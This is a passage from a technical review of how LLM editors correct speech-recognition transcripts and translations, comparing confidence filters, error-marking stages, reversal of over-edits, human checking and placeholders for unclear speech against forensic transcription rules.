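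The full system changed 1,568 sentences. It made 383 faulty sentences completely correct and introduced errors into 98 correct ones, or about one for every four it fixed. The other 1,087 must have contained errors before and after the change. The final check can't prevent a plausible mistake because it tests whether the model followed the procedure, not whether the new word matches the audio.

### Using the recogniser's confidence

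The recogniser can also indicate where it was unsure. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, scored each word from 0 to 1. A word scores 1 if the recogniser put all its probability on one option and 0 if it spread the probability evenly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model to correct transcripts of people with Parkinson's disease, and compared four ways of using it:

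- It edits every sentence.
- It edits a sentence only if at least one word scores below a threshold.
- It edits a sentence only if the average for the whole sentence is below a threshold.
- It edits every sentence, but sees the score beside each word and has learned from examples with scores.

| Recordings | Unedited | Every sentence | One doubtful word | Doubtful sentence | Scores in the prompt |
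|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, sentences many people read | 15.64% | 4.69% | 4.55% | 8.08% | 4.95% |
| Parkinson's, individual commands and free speech | 9.94% | 10.56% | 9.87% | 9.94% | 9.48% |
| A separate collection, other conditions | 10.83% | 20.01% | 10.73% | 10.73% | 10.58% |

On the separate collection, editing everything nearly doubled the WER, and all three uses of confidence prevented this. In one sentence, the recogniser correctly wrote "Cub bear teased his papa", with a confidence score of 0.99 for "teased". The unrestricted editor changed "teased" to "asked", while the editor that saw the scores kept "teased". Forms of "ask" had appeared 424 times in the unrestricted editor's training data, and forms of "tease" seven times.

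On the first set, filtering by sentence blocked many good repairs because a sentence's average score can stay above the threshold even when one word is doubtful. For example, if nine words in a ten-word sentence score 0.99 and one scores 0.50, the geometric mean, which the researchers used, is 0.92. With a threshold of 0.90, the doubtful word would go uncorrected. A word-by-word filter would catch it. Editing helped so much on this set partly because many speakers read the same sentences, and the editor had probably seen many of them in training.

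Confidence scores helped the editor find sentences to correct more than they improved its edits. For individual commands and free speech, the editor with scores improved 24.3% of low-confidence sentences and worsened 12.0%. It improved 10.1% of high-confidence sentences and worsened 5.0%. In both groups, it improved about two sentences for each one it worsened.

The benefit also depends on the formula used to calculate confidence scores. When the same editor worked on Whisper's output for the separate collection, the WER ranged from 8.51% to 15.40% across formulas, compared with 8.64% without editing. Hernandez and colleagues report results only for the best filter thresholds, so a developer who must choose one in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

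### Marking errors in a translation first

Translation researchers can limit an editor to particular phrases by having another model mark the errors first. *Diagnose, Then Repair* describes a system for translating an online shop's product texts. An evaluator, Claude Opus 4.5, receives the source, the draft and similar sentences from the company's past translations. For each error, it returns the exact words, the type of error, its severity and a replacement. A separate editor then follows an "edit contract", which requires minimal changes to the marked words and no changes elsewhere. The editor also logs the old text, the new text and a reason for each change.

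The table gives COMET scores (higher is better) for this system, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the editor, and for a single stage in which Opus both found and fixed the errors.

| Into | Unedited | One stage | Separate evaluator and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 86.39 | 89.38 | 89.93 |
| Chinese | 87.76 | 88.70 | 90.80 |
| Spanish | 83.01 | 89.59 | 90.93 |
| French | 87.19 | 90.83 | 90.81 |
| Italian | 87.36 | 91.25 | 91.05 |
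| Japanese | 89.08 | 93.48 | 92.87 |

The paper concludes that separating the roles is generally better, but this pairing won in only three of the six languages. The models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the roles.

The contract had little measurable effect, and nearly all the gain came from the past translations. In German, a basic error-marking prompt raised the score by 0.08. Adding the contract and a detailed list of error types increased the gain to 0.18, and including the past translations increased it to 3.54. The test references came from the same store of translations, so an editor that copied the shop's usual terms would match them more often.

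A second round of editing lowered the German text's score for five of the seven models, left it unchanged for one and raised it by 0.14 for one. A single round already took a median of 10.9 seconds per segment.

Kocmi and colleagues also found that when Cohere's system marked and then edited errors in its translations, its general translation score rose, but the share of required glossary terms in the output fell from 89.7% to 87.9%. A customer with a fixed vocabulary might prefer the unedited draft.

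### Reversing excess changes

A developer can let the editor change too much and then undo the excess, instead of restraining the editor. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (Park, Do and Lee, 2025) applies this approach to grammar correction. GPT-3.5 receives a sentence with the instruction to "find as many errors as you can". A smaller trained model then writes the final sentence using both the original and GPT-3.5's version.

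The smaller model learned from two target versions of each training sentence. The first was a human correction. The second kept only the GPT-3.5 edits that matched the human correction and restored the original wording everywhere else. Training on the second version taught the model which of GPT-3.5's edits to reverse.

On a standard test, precision, the share of edits that matched a human correction, rose from 51.9% to 78.0%. Recall, the share of the human corrections that the system made, fell only from 69.4% to 67.8%. In a text that needs 1,000 corrections, GPT-3.5 would make 694 of them and 643 other changes. The second model would leave 678 of the corrections and about 191 other changes.

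Stronger filtering lowers recall more. A smaller version of the second model had 73.1% precision and 67.9% recall when trained only on human corrections. Training it only on the other target raised precision to 78.0% but lowered recall to 59.8%.

The method suits grammar correction because the second model has the original sentence, which is the evidence it needs to judge an edit. Excess changes to a transcript would be harder to identify from the text alone, and Park and colleagues didn't test transcripts. The audio would probably help, since it reduced the damage Gemini did.

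### Sending selected sentences to a person

Forensic experts recommend settling disputed words before a jury sees them. A pipeline can send doubtful passages to a person before anyone relies on the text. Johnson, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Framework for LLM-assisted Human Annotation of Speech Datasets*, tested a version of this on company earnings calls:

1. Whisper transcribes the call.
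2. GPT-4o picks ten sentences that are likely to contain misspelt names.
3. A person corrects those sentences.
4. GPT-4o uses them as examples to correct the rest, ten sentences at a time.
5. If the new version of a block differs from the old by more than 25% of its words, the program keeps the old one.

GPT-4o raised the WER from 11.05% to 11.80% without the human examples, but lowered it to 10.92% with them. The gain was much clearer for the names of people, organisations and buildings. The transcripts captured 91.1% of these names, up from 83.7%, and 93.8% of the names in the transcripts were right, up from 91.6%. For example, GPT-4o could fix "AFIMET" elsewhere when one of the corrected sentences contained "Affimed", but it was unlikely to fix a name that none of the ten sentences contained.

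With another way of picking sentences, the 25% limit reduced the WER from 71.91% to 10.76%. But the limit can't catch "hair" becoming "hearing", because changing one word in ten sentences is well below 25%.

Johnson and colleagues took the corrected sentences from existing reference transcripts rather than having someone correct them during the experiment, so the experiment simulated a perfect checker. The York participants often missed errors, and a real checker who sees Whisper's wording first might do the same.

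### Leaving a gap

Speech recognisers normally write something for every stretch of speech. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, trained a small version of Whisper to write a placeholder where it was unsure, much as a transcriber writes U/I. To make the training examples, they ran the recogniser on known recordings and replaced its errors with placeholders. They then rewarded the model with this score:

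score = (correct words − errors − α × words covered by placeholders) ÷ words in the reference

An error is a wrong, missing or added word. An unnecessary placeholder also carries a penalty of α. To set α, the researchers showed 42 people pairs of transcripts, one with errors and one with gaps, beside the correct text and asked which transcript was more reliable. The answers gave an α of about 0.51.

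With that value, the score favours a lot of guessing. A right word adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 1, and a gap subtracts 0.51. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, it beats a gap when:

p − (1 − p) > −0.51, or p > 0.25

A forensic transcriber wouldn't write a word that had only a one-in-four chance of being right. Developers can use the method for evidence, but they would have to raise the penalty for a wrong word from 1 point to about 14 if they want a gap to score better than any word that is less than 90% certain.

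On clear audiobooks, training raised the model's score from 0.860 to 0.881. The model got about as many words right as before, so most of the gain came from writing fewer wrong ones. Simply replacing low-confidence words with placeholders raised the score only to 0.865. Training raised the score much more in heavy noise, by 0.27.

Instructions alone are less reliable. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) asked two systems questions about short recordings of people reading aloud. One system, Qwen2-Audio, processed the audio directly, and the other gave a Whisper transcript to a text model. For 235 of the 376 questions, the recording didn't contain the answer. Although both systems were allowed to say they didn't know, Qwen2-Audio answered 69.8% of these unanswerable questions and the transcript-based system answered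 67.7%. The transcript-based system also refused to answer 11.3% of the answerable questions.

Tests with synthetic speech can hide this problem. On a subset of the same questions, the transcript-based system answered 11.1% of the unanswerable ones when a speech synthesiser read the passages and 65.9% when people did. Synthetic speech is easier to transcribe, so the text model could more easily detect that an answer was missing.

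A pipeline can also check the recording before the model processes it. *SURE-Voice* (2026) describes a gate that blocks audio without clear speech from one main speaker. On such audio, the gate raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 1.4% to 91.4%. Most of the remaining errors involved sounds such as crying, laughter, clapping and breathing. Listeners in the Bain experiment heard breathing as words, so the gate is weakest on a type of sound that a forensic transcriber would most want it to block.

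### Repeated and independent drafts

Making several drafts may help a model less than it helps human transcribers. When Nesterenko and colleagues sampled ten answers to each unanswerable question, Qwen2-Audio was consistent on 92% of the questions, typically inventing the same answer every time. Disagreement among the ten answers predicted which questions it would wrongly answer no better than chance.

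A small program that read the model's internal state before the model answered did better, scoring 0.773 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That result is based on only 25 questions that the model handled correctly, and the researchers chose the best of 16 versions of the program.

Forensic experts also listen to a recording before they see anyone else's wording. The closest test of this with a model is a control used by Kudryavtsev and colleagues, in which the model transcribed the audio without seeing a draft. On medical dictation, this fresh transcription helped Gemini but raised the WER of the open-weight model Voxtral from 43.9% to 65.0%. Nearly all of the increase came from inserted words, about one for every two words spoken, so having a draft may have kept Voxtral's output to a sensible length. The result is uncertain, and on Russian audiobooks fresh transcription lowered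 Voxtral's WER by 6.1 points.

Withholding the draft can also reduce accuracy more when the audio is poor. On 250 synthetic recordings, Gemini's WER was 0.57 points higher without its draft than with it. After the researchers added echo and heavy noise, the difference grew to 1.43 points. But Gemini's drafts were mostly right, and a seriously wrong draft might reduce accuracy instead, as the wrong transcripts in Billa's test did.

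None of these tests includes the second half of the forensic procedure, in which someone compares the fresh transcript with the other one and investigates the differences.

### From forensic rules to pipeline designs

The table matches the rules to designs. "No direct test" means that none of these studies measured the effect of that design on fidelity.

| Forensic rule | Pipeline design | Evidence | Gap |
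|---|---|---|---|
| Listen before learning about the case | A first pass from the audio alone | No direct test. Fresh transcription helped Gemini and had mixed effects on Voxtral (Kudryavtsev and colleagues) | Comparing the fresh text with the other system's text |
| Release context in stages | Supply names or past translations after the first draft | Verified examples improved names (Johnson and colleagues) | Early against late release; misleading context |
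| Make several drafts | Repeat the task | Ten answers usually agreed, even when invented (Nesterenko and colleagues) | Drafts of unclear speech |
| Use independent transcribers | Compare the output of separate systems | No direct test | Errors that both systems share |
| Add, omit and change nothing | Edit only doubtful or marked text; reverse excess changes | Less damage, but some blocked repairs (Hernandez and colleagues; Park and colleagues) | Small changes of meaning |
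| Mark unintelligible speech | Placeholders and refusals | Training worked better than a simple threshold (Huang and colleagues) | Whether a later editor fills the gap |
| Give time points | Link each edit to the audio | No direct test | Whether checkers find more errors |
| State the limits in a report | Log a reason for every edit | No direct test. One editor writes such a log (*Diagnose, Then Repair*) | Whether the reasons are true or useful |
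| Keep the recording as the primary evidence | Keep the audio and raw output; limit edits to the recogniser's candidates | Limits cut damage on some sets and blocked repairs on others (Ma and colleagues) | Whether people consult the audio |
| Settle disputes before the jury sees the text | Send doubtful passages to a person | Reference transcripts stood in for people (Johnson and colleagues) | Real checkers, who may be primed |
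| Keep a verbatim record beside a reading copy | Store two linked texts and smooth only one | No direct test | Whether readers open the record |

The logged reason needs particular caution because a model can write a convincing reason for a wrong edit, just as Llama-3.1-8B wrote convincing reasons for approving wrong answers to maths problems. A reason is more useful if it points to something a person can check, such as a time in the recording or an entry in a list of names.

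### One doubtful phrase in two pipelines

In an invented case, a farm worker describes how a trailer rolled down a hill while a colleague was unloading it. One word could be either "bale" or "brake", and "brake" would make the colleague responsible for the accident.

| Step | Pipeline that overwrites | Pipeline that keeps the original |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | Writes "He, er, took the bale off 'fore it rolled" | Writes the same words, and saves them with the time (14:32) and its second candidate, "brake" |
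| Second pass | None | A model in a new session transcribes the passage from the audio alone and marks the word as unclear |
| Editor | Reads a summary of the accident and changes "bale" to "brake" | Proposes "brake", and logs that the reason is the summary and not the sound |
| Person | Reads the finished sentence and sees nothing wrong | Listens before seeing either word, and can't decide |
| Verbatim record | None | "He, er, took the [unclear] off 'fore it rolled" |
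| Reading copy | "He took the brake off before it rolled." | "He took the [unclear, 14:32] off before it rolled." |

Both pipelines remove the hesitation and write "before" in full, but only the second keeps a text with the worker's own words. It also stores both candidates, the second transcript, and the log in a file separate from the reading copy, because a reader who sees "brake" may then hear it in the recording.

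If the worker said "bale", the first pipeline has damaged a correct transcript, and someone could lose their job as a result. The second has lost a correct word, but anyone can recover it from the saved output. If the worker said "brake", the first pipeline has corrected a real error and the second has blocked that correction. The second pipeline is also slower because it needs an extra model pass and some of a person's time. Nobody has measured how often each outcome would occur, because none of these studies tested the second pipeline as a whole.

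### What to measure

An overall error rate would unfairly penalize the second pipeline for marking a word "[unclear]" even when no listener can make it out. Different designs also fail in different ways, so each needs its own measures.

| Design | Measures to report |
|---|---|
| Any editor that overwrites | Break-rate, words repaired, words damaged and unsupported insertions |
| Choice from a list, or filling blanks | The same, plus true repairs the list made impossible |
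| Error detection and confidence filters | Break-rate, and the share of faulty sentences the filter left alone |
| Editing marked errors | Damage inside the marked words and outside them |
| Reversing excess changes | Damage removed and true repairs undone |
| Human checking | Errors left in checked and unchecked passages, and time spent |
| Placeholders and refusals | Correct abstentions and unnecessary ones |
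| Verbatim record with a reading copy | Damage in each text, counted separately |

Unsupported insertions are added words that match nothing in the audio. An automatic count of insertions also includes hesitations that the speaker made but the reference transcript leaves out, so someone has to check the added words against the audio.

A checker counts damage in a reading copy by comparing it with the verbatim record and ignoring permitted changes, such as removing "er". A model could do some of this checking, preferably with a detailed checklist like the one that made Kaliutau's judges stricter.

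The rate of correct abstention is the share of unintelligible passages that the system marks as unclear, and the rate of unnecessary abstention is the share of clear passages that it marks as unclear. Developers need both figures, since a system that marked everything as unclear would score perfectly on the first. The test recordings must also include passages that trained listeners couldn't understand. Most speech collections omit these passages because there is no agreed transcript for them. In Harrington and colleagues' recordings, CrisperWhisper never marked such a passage as unclear.
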